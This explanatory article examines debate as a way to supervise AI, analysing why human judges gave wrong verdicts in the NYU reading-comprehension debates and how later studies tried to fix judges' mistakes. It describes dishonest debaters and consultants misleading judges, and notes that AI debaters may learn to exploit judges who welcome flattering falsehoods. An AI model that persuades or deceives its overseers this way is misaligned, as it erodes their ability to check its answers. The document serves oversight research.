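# Judges' reasoning errors and wrong verdicts in human debate experiments

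## The NYU debate experiment and how its judges performed

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI). Two informed debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. The debaters are meant to be AI systems, and the judge a person or a model that imitates one. Researchers have also run debates with people in every role, to find out how well human judges perform before AI systems are trained to persuade them. In 2023 a team at New York University (NYU), led by Julian Michael, ran such an experiment with skilled human debaters. The judges could not read the text in dispute, yet they reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. The causes of the 24 wrong verdicts matter because the case for debate depends heavily on the judge.

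### Why debate needs a good judge

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This becomes unreliable once raters can no longer tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information.

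In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could never list every consideration for and against both places, but doesn't need to. Each agent attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments until it reaches something the judge can settle. That one line is enough because a strong agent with a better reply would have used it.

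All this hangs on a claim that Irving and colleagues put at the centre of the proposal: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent that trains to win should learn honesty, because every lie hands the opponent an opening. They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let the judge be a fast procedure H that takes a question q and returns true or false. Working alone, such a judge can settle only the problems in the class P, those with a quick solution. A judge who checks a single agent's proposed proof x, and so asks whether some x makes H(q, x) true, reaches the larger class NP. With two opposing agents the question becomes whether there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends with the judge saying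 yes:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the agents play perfectly and the number of turns grows only polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The agents do the hard work, and the judge only checks the end of the debate. This result assumes that the judge, H, never makes a mistake, but a human judge can overlook a refutation in the transcript and let an easily refuted lie win.

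Irving and colleagues recognized that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The PSPACE result implies only that *some* level of judging ability is enough, and they wrote that experiments would have to show whether people reach it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, compares debate to an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust can become less biased through debate, while a judge who welcomes flattering falsehoods will hear more of them, because debaters learn what wins. Irving and Askell suspected that there was a threshold between the two cases but called this "only intuition". Models in 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters, using questions with known true answers, plausible false ones and at least a few facts that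 the judge could check.

### The protocol

The first debate experiments at NYU found no gain in judges' accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In these experiments the judges had 90 seconds with the passage, so they may have trusted their own skimming over the arguments, and no debater had to defend a claim beyond a single rebuttal. Michael's team hid the passage from judges and let each debate run for as long as the judge wanted.

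The questions came from *QuALITY* (2021), by Pang, Parrish and colleagues, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts that average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. Five readers then tried each question under time pressure, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while three to five others answered after reading the text at their own pace. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers missed it. Michael's team took hard questions about science fiction stories, kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and reduced the options for each to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

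Two participants who have read the story take one answer each. The debater with the correct answer is called honest, even if some of what they say is false, and the debater with the incorrect answer is called dishonest. The judge sees the question and both answers, and records a probability for each answer. The debaters then write their opening speeches simultaneously, so neither can frame the dispute for the other, and the dishonest debater has to invent a story without first seeing the honest debater's. A speech can have up to 750 characters, with up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge can rely only on the quotations, because the software verifies them against the text, while anything else in a speech may be false.

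After the openings, the judge updates the two probabilities and may question either side or make demands of it. The debaters answer one after the other and the judge updates again, repeating this until the judge ends the debate. In pilot runs, Michael's team left the judge out of the exchange. Honest debaters, who knew the story, tended to overestimate how clear their case was to someone who did not, and they let debates end too soon.

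In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael's team instead instructed judges only to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, because even an honest debater can misread a story and a judge cannot always tell whether somebody has lied.

Each judge earned a score for the final probability p on the correct answer, less a small charge for t extra rounds:

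score = log₂ p − 0.05t

Before the deduction for each round, a judge who puts 99% on the right answer scores about −0.01, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6. The steep penalty for confident error rewards honest reporting. A judge who believes one answer is 70% likely can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70%, −1 by reporting 50%, and −2.00 by reporting 99%, because the 30% chance of a very bad score outweighs the small gain from being right. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that any report other than the judge's true belief scores worse on average. The deduction doesn't change this, since it depends on the length of the debate and not on the judge's report. The designers also kept it low enough that a judge at 90% gains from another round that raises their confidence by as little as two percentage points.

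Nineteen people took part: twelve from the university's debate team, six researchers (including members of the team that designed the experiment), and one master's student. They switched between debating and judging. Usually two or three of them read a given story and debated it while the others judged, and nobody judged the same story twice.

### The comparison with consultancy

To provide a baseline for the 84% accuracy, the team had the same pool of people judge consultancies, in which the judge hears a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time. The consultant may use 1,500 characters a round, 500 of them in quotation, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is right. A dishonest consultant gains nothing by refusing to answer questions, because silence would reveal the dishonesty. *Empirical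 Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), a talk on this line of research, treats consultancy, where a person assesses one expert's case with no opponent to attack it, as the stand-in for RLHF.

The team used one question, which it ran under both debate and consultancy, as an illustration. In a spy story called "The Cool War", a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In the three-round debate, the judge leaned 70% towards the false answer after the opening speeches. The honest debater then quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and the judge ended 99% confident in the correct answer. In the consultancy, the judge heard only the case for the false answer.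 Over eleven speeches, this judge asked for the opening of the story, its last lines and evidence for the other side. The consultant supplied a good deal, including the Cubans' arrest, but never the passage in which Pashkov plants the invoice. The judge ended 60% confident in the false answer and remarked that evidence might be hidden.

Consultancy is a somewhat harsh baseline because half of the consultants are required to argue for a wrong answer. An AI model answering an ordinary question has no such requirement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests AI debate as a source of training signal, removes this requirement from its version of consultancy to make the comparison cleaner. The NYU margin is best read as the value of having an opponent when the expert has a 50% chance of defending a wrong answer.

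### Accuracy and calibration

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Debate judges were right more often than consultancy judges and needed about two-thirds as many rounds. The ten-point difference in accuracy is narrowly significant (p = 0.04), and remains so (p = 0.049) when the analysis allows for some judges being better than others. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of about zero to 21 points. The sample size is one reason for caution. Others are that debates about the same story are not fully independent, the consultancies came later in the project with a somewhat different mix of people, and the team did not correct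 for testing several comparisons, although this was the one it had set out to test. To that extent, the direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size does not.

A judge who declared 50% confidence at the outset and stopped there would have scored −1. Debate judges scored better than that on average, while consultancy judges scored worse because they lost more points to extra rounds and confident wrong answers than they gained from what they learned. Dishonest consultants won 40% of their cases.

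Even a perfect judge would not have reached 100% accuracy, because some of the questions were faulty. After each debate, the debaters, who knew the story, rated how correct the official answer was. They called it a toss-up about 10% of the time and leaned against it or rejected it about 3% of the time. Counting each toss-up as half a correct answer, the team estimated the highest possible accuracy at about 92.5%. By that estimate, faulty questions account for nearly half of the 16-point shortfall, and mistakes by judges and debaters account for the remaining 8.5 points. The estimate is rough, and the true maximum may be higher, because debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question's writer had intended even when they disagreed with it. Accuracy also varied considerably among judges. Those in the better half each reached at least 90% on human debates, and the top two made no mistakes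 in the 36 they judged between them.

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. The team measured it by sorting verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so a score of zero would be perfect. Debate judges were also better calibrated than consultancy judges, but in both procedures judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident. Only 88% of debate verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were correct. Below 90%, debate judges tended to be underconfident and consultancy judges overconfident. Overconfidence at the top of the scale is worrying for oversight because a supervisor who is wrong but 95% sure will not withhold judgment, as they could if they knew the debate had failed to settle the question.

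When the team replaced the human experts with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The difference was not significant.

### What kind of judge, and what kind of expert

The judges had no strong prior opinions on the questions, such as why Pashkov sold the guns, so the experiment could not test the danger that Irving and colleagues put first, that a judge might already believe a false statement. Later work has begun to test this. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what human judges believed beforehand. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, while among judges who heard a single expert it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging about people's willingness to change their minds, but the debate group started lower and had more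 room to improve, and more than four in ten of its final answers were still wrong.

The debaters' advantage was also narrow. Irving and colleagues had suggested that early experiments use debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better, and the NYU debaters knew a story that takes about half an hour to read. They did not reason in ways the judge couldn't follow. Once judges saw the right passage, they could usually understand it, which may not be true when the expert is better at reasoning or persuasion.

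## Judges or debaters: what the 24 wrong verdicts show

Some judges reached a wrong verdict because nobody showed them the passage that would have settled the question, and others because they missed it when it was shown. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tagged the causes of error in every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, to find out how often each occurred. Judges made several kinds of mistake, and made them often, but the most frequent tag was for a lapse by the honest debater. The tags therefore support a weaker claim than the common summary that the judges were mostly to blame.

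### The error table

One verdict can carry several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The numbers in brackets are reconstructed counts.

| Error tag | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge errors* | | |
| Inattentiveness: missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Misled by a false intuition that the dishonest debater played to | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
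| Ended after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Decided on superficial behaviour | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Last-minute swing: switched sides and ended at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Swayed by rhetoric and style | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |
| *Honest debater errors* | | |
| Poor use of evidence | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
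| No clash: left the opponent's arguments unanswered | 21% (5) | 0% |
| Exposed lie: said something false and got caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Confusing debate | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |
| *Data errors* | | |
| Bad question | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| *Subtle errors* | | |
| Question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0% |
| Correct answer is only implicit in the text | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |

Michael and colleagues published only the percentages, but the counts can be worked out from them. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves either 24 or 25 wrong verdicts. If there were 25, every percentage would be a multiple of four, and 46%, 38% and 29% are not. All the percentages match counts out of 24. For example, 11 out of 24 is 45.8%, 9 is 37.5%, 7 is 29.2% and 1 is 4.2%. The consultancy percentages are all multiples of four, which matches 25 wrong verdicts out of 96.

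By these counts, the 24 wrong debate verdicts have 58 tags, or about 2.4 each. Of these tags, 33 concern errors by the judge, 19 concern errors by the honest debater, and six concern the question itself.

### Two readings of the same totals

Those totals give some support to blaming the judges, since well over half the tags are for judges' errors. In eight of the 24 wrong verdicts, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues call early stopping a central reason for judges' mistakes. It also undermines the purpose of a debate, because the debaters never get to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. An honest debater who leaves out a good quotation in the first round may well supply it in the third if the judge asks.

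In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. This was the most common tag, and it is the main reason to blame the honest debaters rather than the judges. A judge cannot know which passage is missing, so one who finds the resulting case weak has arguably made no mistake. In their abstract, Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the errors in human debate to mistakes by the honest debater. That figure may be too low, because it covers only one of the four honest debater tags. With the other three included, the share is somewhere between 46% and 79%.

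The tag totals are a poor way to choose between these explanations because the scheme has seven kinds of judge error that can occur in a debate and only four kinds of error by the honest debater. A judge who skims the opening speeches, misses the best quotation and stops there gets two tags for one hasty reading, though a different scheme could have merged them.

A better measure would be the number of wrong verdicts in which each group made an error, but the published totals give only wide ranges. Judges erred in at least nine, the number tagged for inattentiveness, and possibly in all 24, since there are 33 judge-error tags. Honest debaters erred in at least 11 and at most 19. Either group could therefore have erred in more debates than the other. At most six verdicts can have only tags about the question, so if every wrong verdict received at least one tag, at least 18 involved a mistake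 by the judge, the honest debater or both.

The two most common tags can't be reliably ranked either, since poor use of evidence leads inattentiveness by only two debates. If the 24 verdicts are treated as a random sample, a simple calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 28% to 65% for poor use of evidence and 21% to 57% for inattentiveness. The definitions are also similar. Inattentiveness means the judge missed "a clear argument made by the honest debater", while poor use of evidence means the debater didn't present important evidence "when needed". If an honest debater quotes half of the decisive passage and explains it badly, and the judge overlooks it, whether the argument was clear is a matter of opinion. Changing one such verdict from poor use of evidence to inattentiveness would tie the two tags at ten.

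Four members of the research team tagged the errors, and all four had also debated and judged in the experiment. They knew the task well, but they may have been tagging their own mistakes or their colleagues'. They also knew the right answers, and they drew on feedback forms that participants filled in after learning the result. An unused quotation looks more important to someone who already knows which side was right. Michael and colleagues report no measure of agreement between taggers, so readers can't tell how many of the 58 tags a second reader would have chosen.

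Later work has the same gap. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single AI model, Claude Opus, labelled the judges' behaviour, and nobody checked its labels against those of human reviewers. The NYU verdicts could at least be checked, because Michael et al. (2023) released their data. New taggers would need to read the stories as well as the judges' explanations, since people often don't know what swayed them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, judges rarely noticed the biases that researchers had planted in the debates.

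### A larger set of wrong verdicts

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same tags to 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. The questions came from the same dataset, but the debaters were AI models and every debate lasted three rounds. Among the wrong debate verdicts, 67% involved poor use of evidence by the honest debater and 25% involved an inattentive judge.

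All the judge tags for debates add up to 36%, so judges made an error in at most about 36% of the wrong verdicts, while honest debaters made one in at least 67%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the AI debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy. The debaters often failed to quote a passage that would have proved their case, or repeated quotations they had already used.

This is good evidence that honest debaters can be the main source of wrong verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about the NYU debates. The AI debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and Michael and colleagues had found its predecessor, GPT-4, much worse than people at choosing quotations. The debates had a fixed length, so judges could not stop after one round. Khan and colleagues had also screened their judges, keeping 21 of the 30 they recruited based on their explanations and their agreement with one another. Weaker debaters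 and more carefully chosen judges would both increase the share of wrong verdicts caused by the debaters.

### The dishonest debater's part

The NYU table has no row for the dishonest debater's skill, although dishonest debaters won all 24 of these debates and some of the tags involve them by definition. In the seven verdicts tagged "misled by intuition", the dishonest debater "plays to judge's false intuition". The scheme counts this as the judge's error, but it could equally count as good work by the dishonest debater. Someone also has to expose a lie for the judge to see it, and Michael and colleagues mention judges who ruled against an honest debater because the dishonest one had convinced them, wrongly, that the honest one was lying.

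The opposite kind of case, in which a dishonest debater lost a debate that a more cunning one would have won, is harder to find. There may have been many, and if so, the 84% accuracy overstates how well the method works. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility and explain why they couldn't test it. To spot a missed opportunity, an analyst would have to invent a better dishonest argument, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have rebutted it. An honest debater's missed opportunity is much easier to see, because the better quotation is in the story. The error analysis was therefore likely to find more mistakes by honest debaters than by dishonest ones.

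Any missed opportunities of this kind would be among the 130 right verdicts, which the team did not tag. The missing tags leave another gap, because the same faults also occur in debates that end in right verdicts. In a debate about a story called "The Five Hells of Orion", the judge had to decide whether a human prisoner and his alien captor both felt excitement or both felt alarm. After one round the judge reasoned that nobody would be excited to be in a cell, put 99% on alarm, and was right. Had the answer been excitement, the team could have tagged the same conduct twice, for stopping after a single round and for trusting intuition. Nobody can say how much stopping early raised the risk of a wrong verdict without knowing how often judges stopped after one round and were right.

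Bad questions didn't always lead to wrong verdicts either. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors in a story called "Rx". The honest debater had to defend the answer "unknown" and the dishonest debater "blood" and "brain", although the story gives the specialties as medicine and surgery. The judge assigned 60% probability to "unknown", which counted as correct.

The tags are also hard to reconcile with the team's estimate that faulty questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%. That estimate implies 11 or 12 unavoidable wrong verdicts in 154 debates, yet only three carry the bad-question tag, and at most six carry any tag that concerns the question. The true ceiling may be higher, as the team allowed, or the taggers may have blamed people for some wrong verdicts on questions that were arguable. If the taggers did, the counts of judge errors and honest debater errors are both somewhat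 too high.

### Two wrong verdicts up close

Michael and colleagues chose a debate about the story "The Avenger" to illustrate early stopping. The story opens just after the narrator, Robert, a superhuman created to fight alien invaders, has killed the scientist Peter. The question asks what the reader can eventually understand about this scene. The correct answer is that Robert is torn, because he has feelings about the killing despite his logical nature. The false answer is that he has completely embraced cold logic.

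In the opening speeches, the honest debater quoted Robert's remark that a tear was running down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" and saying that he did not understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge complained that the honest debater relied on early information, predicted that there was "likely to be no follow up", and ended the debate, giving the false answer a 70% probability.

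Much of the blame here clearly belongs to the judge. The question was about the opening scene, so it called for early information. Only the judge could end the debate, and ending it made the prediction of no follow-up come true. According to the dishonest debater's own summary, the story jumps back in time after the opening, so Robert spoke of his logic before the killing and shed the tear after it. The honest debater could have pointed this out in a second round. Another round would have taken 0.05 points off the judge's score, while the wrong verdict scored −1.74.

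Still, the honest debater had done little to explain why the tear mattered. Michael and colleagues describe the verdict as highly confident, but a judge who is 70% confident expects to be wrong three times in ten.

The second debate, about "Stalemate in Space", lasted four rounds. In the story, Evelyn poses as a dancer to infiltrate the compound of Perat, an enemy commander who can read minds. The correct answer is that Perat trusts her because she has fooled him, and the false answer is that he manipulates her by probing her true consciousness.

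The dishonest debater opened with a line in which Perat never took "his probe from her mind", and the judge leaned 65% towards the false answer. The honest debater then quoted a phrase from almost immediately afterwards in the story, "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", and the judge moved to 75% for the correct answer.

By then the dishonest debater had also argued that Perat manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father, Lord Kane. The honest debater replied that a different woman had killed Kane. Michael and colleagues identified this debate as one in which the honest debater lied on purpose, and this was apparently the lie they meant. The dishonest debater answered with quotations that placed Evelyn on the balcony with Perat. The judge's confidence in the false answer was 67% by the third round and 99% at the end. The judge's closing comment was entirely about who had been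 on the balcony.

Michael and colleagues say that the honest debater lost because of the lie. The lie probably was decisive, but the judge also made a serious mistake. One round earlier, the judge had noted that the dishonest debater had no evidence about Evelyn's "true consciousness" and had never answered the point about eluding the probe. In the last round, the dishonest debater quoted a line in which Evelyn prepares "to receive and deceive a mental probe", and the honest debater pointed this out. Yet the judge decided the question on a side issue, with almost complete confidence. The dishonest debater also contributed to the wrong verdict by cutting a quotation short and drawing the honest debater into an argument about a murder.

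Something similar happened in a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", where the honest debater was mistaken about where some emeralds were hidden, and admitted it. The judge called this the second "flat-out lie" and put 90% on the other answer, although the dishonest debater had conceded that there was no direct evidence for it. Nobody had told the judges to punish lies heavily, but Michael and colleagues found that they usually did when a debater was caught in an obvious one. In both debates, the honest debater's false statement and the judge's poor response contributed to the wrong verdict, which can't sensibly be blamed on either one alone.

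### How consultancy goes wrong

The causes are easier to separate in consultancy. In 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants won 40% of the time, so if they argued half of the 96 consultancies, they won about 19, and this problem contributed to roughly two-thirds of those wins. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their wrong consultancy verdicts. They point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist.

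Michael and colleagues list this under judge errors, but the judge may have done nothing wrong. A consultancy about a story called "Muck Man" shows what a judge might have to do to reach the right answer. The question asks for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have altered for life on another planet. The consultant argued, falsely, that it was superhuman powers; the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The judge noticed gaps between the quotations and asked the consultant to fill them in, specifying their exact positions in the text. For one gap, the consultant supplied the words on either side but left out the middle. When the judge insisted, the consultant gave the missing words in the eighth speech: "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's confidence in the correct answer then rose from 60% to 90%.

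Michael and colleagues call that outcome atypical. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted the same words in the opening speech, even if the judge did not suspect they existed. Honest debaters did not always find the quotation they needed, as the 11 tags for poor use of evidence show, but they had read the story and had good reason to look.

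## The case that judges' mistakes can be corrected

Many of the NYU judges' mistakes look like bad habits, such as skimming speeches, misreading questions and giving a verdict before anyone could respond to their reasoning. Michael and colleagues think that better training and a few changes to the procedure could prevent many of these errors. They suggest an extra round before an early or sudden verdict, stronger rewards for being right, calibration training, better software and help from AI. Eventually, an AI judge trained on the verdicts of well-trained people would do most of the judging. The team tried none of this apart from some coaching, but later experiments have tested similar remedies.

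### An extra round

The simplest proposal is to require judges to hear one more round if they want to stop after the first round or immediately after changing sides. Eight of the 24 wrong verdicts came at one of these points. If the extra round had corrected all eight without turning any right verdict wrong, accuracy would have risen from 84% (130 of 154 debates) to about 90% (138 of 154).

The real gain would almost certainly be smaller. A judge with a false intuition may keep it through another round, and the dishonest debater would also get another speech. The rule would also apply to judges who stopped early and were right. If eight of them switched to the wrong answer after the extra round, there would be no net gain.

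Still, the debate about "The Cool War" shows how a second round can correct a judge's careless mistake. After the openings, the judge leaned towards the false answer and complained that the honest debater had not mentioned any arms, though the debater had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The honest debater pointed this out in the second round, and the judge apologised and changed sides.

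Some evidence suggests that extra rounds help AI judges less. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post about code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals left the judges' scores essentially unchanged. The result may not carry over to the NYU setting, because the judges in the post did not have to wait for someone to quote a story they couldn't see.

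### Why judges stopped anyway

The scoring rule already gave NYU judges a reason to continue. A judge who is 70% confident can expect a score of −0.88, and another round deducts 0.05. The round is therefore worthwhile if it raises the expected score, before the deduction, above −0.83. This happens if the judge expects to finish about 74% confident in whichever answer then looks better.

Judges can expect another round to make them surer of whichever answer they then favour, but not to raise their probability for the answer they favour now. If they expected that, they should already have reported a higher probability. For example, a judge at 70% might have a 92% chance of ending at 74% for the same answer and an 8% chance of ending at 74% for the other one, which averages out at about 70% for the original answer. One useful quotation could easily move a judge that much, so the judge of "The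 Avenger", who stopped at 70%, probably gave up points by stopping.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judging another round took time and effort, which their formula left out. This is plausible because NYU paid its judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and a good score earned only a higher place on a leaderboard. Debates could also take a long time. The judge of "The Cool War" blamed the missed quotation on their state of mind "last week", and anyone who returns to a debate after a week has to read it again.

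If judges stopped to save effort, a larger reward might persuade them to continue, but a compulsory round seems safer because it doesn't depend on how tired they are.

### Rewards and help from AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and two kinds of AI assistance, though not full debates. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and knew it was usually right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

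Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a single-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, which is when a supervisor is most needed, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. People who read the arguments were also somewhat worse calibrated.

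The researchers told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on accuracy. However, participants could earn the bonus only if an AI's accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points when it imitated their way of questioning the model, not by answering correctly themselves. Nobody earned it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how judges would perform if they were better rewarded for correct verdicts.

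The second study came closer to testing whether stronger rewards improve accuracy. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Only the second wave, made up of the last 39 freelancers, could earn $15 for each correct answer. Among freelancers who had no other assistance, accuracy was 74% in both waves. This suggests that stronger rewards may not help, although the researchers also changed the instructions between waves and did not assign people to them at random.

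The study mainly tested guided research. Half of the freelancers received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list (p = 0.19). Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Many participants seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One explained a wrong answer by writing, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B".

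The guidance was mediocre. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In the published version of the paper (2026), Recchia and colleagues point out that they did not test debate over several rounds. A debate judge doesn't have to find the contrary evidence alone, because an opponent is looking for it. Rewards might also work better in debate. A freelancer can't gain a surgeon's expertise in 20 minutes, however hard they try, but the NYU judges who stopped early could have had more evidence by asking for it.

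### Skill, feedback and calibration

The top two NYU judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, which suggests there is a skill to learn. But Michael and colleagues identified them after seeing the results, and the top performers in any group tend to have been lucky as well as good. If these two judged 18 debates each, a judge with 84% accuracy would have had about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right. That is unlikely for any particular judge, but less surprising for the best of a group.

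A better guide is the statistical model the team fitted to all the verdicts. It expresses accuracy as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. For human debates the average is 1.8, which corresponds to 86% accuracy, and judges vary modestly around it, with a variance of 0.2. A judge one standard deviation below the average would be right about 79% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above it about 90%. If training could bring an average judge up to that higher level, accuracy would rise by about five points.

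Skill seems to have mattered more when judges questioned a single GPT-4 consultant. The same statistical model implies a range from about 52% to 97%, a rough estimate from 76 consultancies. How a judge asks questions probably matters more when no opponent is there to expose a bad answer.

Michael and colleagues focused most of their coaching on debates and consultancies that had gone wrong, which participants reviewed in regular feedback sessions. Participants already had plenty of experience with human debates when these sessions began, so they mainly discussed consultancies and AI debaters.

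Judges learned to ask human consultants for a lot of evidence and to have them extend particular quotations, giving line numbers. Suggesting a rival account of the story also helped, because the consultant would try harder to disprove it and might get caught in a lie. With GPT-4, judges could ask for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the right answer when the model was arguing for the wrong one. Dishonest consultants also learned that they could deny that the story had any contrary evidence, or win trust by seeming cooperative.

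Much of this advice depends on weaknesses that a better debater would not have, and the team published no comparison of judges' accuracy before and after the sessions. No controlled trial of training for debate judges appears to have been published. Khan and colleagues ran seven small experiments with human judges over five weeks, but they were refining their procedure and trying out new debaters. Each experiment used different questions, so the results cannot show whether the judges improved with practice.

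The NYU judges learned the right answer after every debate, and a chart on the screen showed what they would score if either answer were correct. They were still overconfident when they felt most certain, so calibration training would have to do more than tell judges when they were wrong.

Debate may improve judges' calibration. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 among judges who saw a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 among those who heard a single consultant.

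Supervisors could also discard the verdicts that judges were unsure about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues found that accuracy after a debate rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when they kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A stricter cut-off of 85 left little more than a quarter of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75.0%.

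### An AI judge

People can't judge enough debates to train an AI system directly, so Michael and colleagues want to use human verdicts to train an AI judge, which would then train the debaters. Part of this plan worked in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up that Michael co-wrote. Researchers built a calibrated AI judge and trained models to win debates that it judged, which made its verdicts more accurate.

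It is less clear what an AI judge should learn from. A judge trained to predict human verdicts will copy human mistakes, but one trained to predict the correct answers might ignore the debate and rely on information from its training data. That is a real danger when the debates are about old science fiction stories that are freely available online. Michael and colleagues think human verdicts might help prevent this, but aren't sure they would be enough. They also want people to keep checking the AI judge as the debaters improve and the subjects change.

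### Several judges instead of one

Another remedy is to accept that individual judges will make mistakes and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues studied this in October 2026 in a set of experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who judged alone, 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way.

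The researchers then reanalyzed verdicts from three of the experiments. They sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict, though the judges had never voted together. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In those three experiments, individual judges were right between 54% and 63% of the time after the debate, so the majority was probably only a few points more accurate than its average member. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate.

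Simple arithmetic explains why voting sometimes helps a lot and sometimes does harm. If three judges decide independently and each has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least two of them are right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is more reliable than a single judge only if each judge is usually right. If three judges were each right 84% of the time, as judges were in the NYU debates, and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 93% of the time. If each were right only 30% of the time, the majority would be right only 22% of the time.

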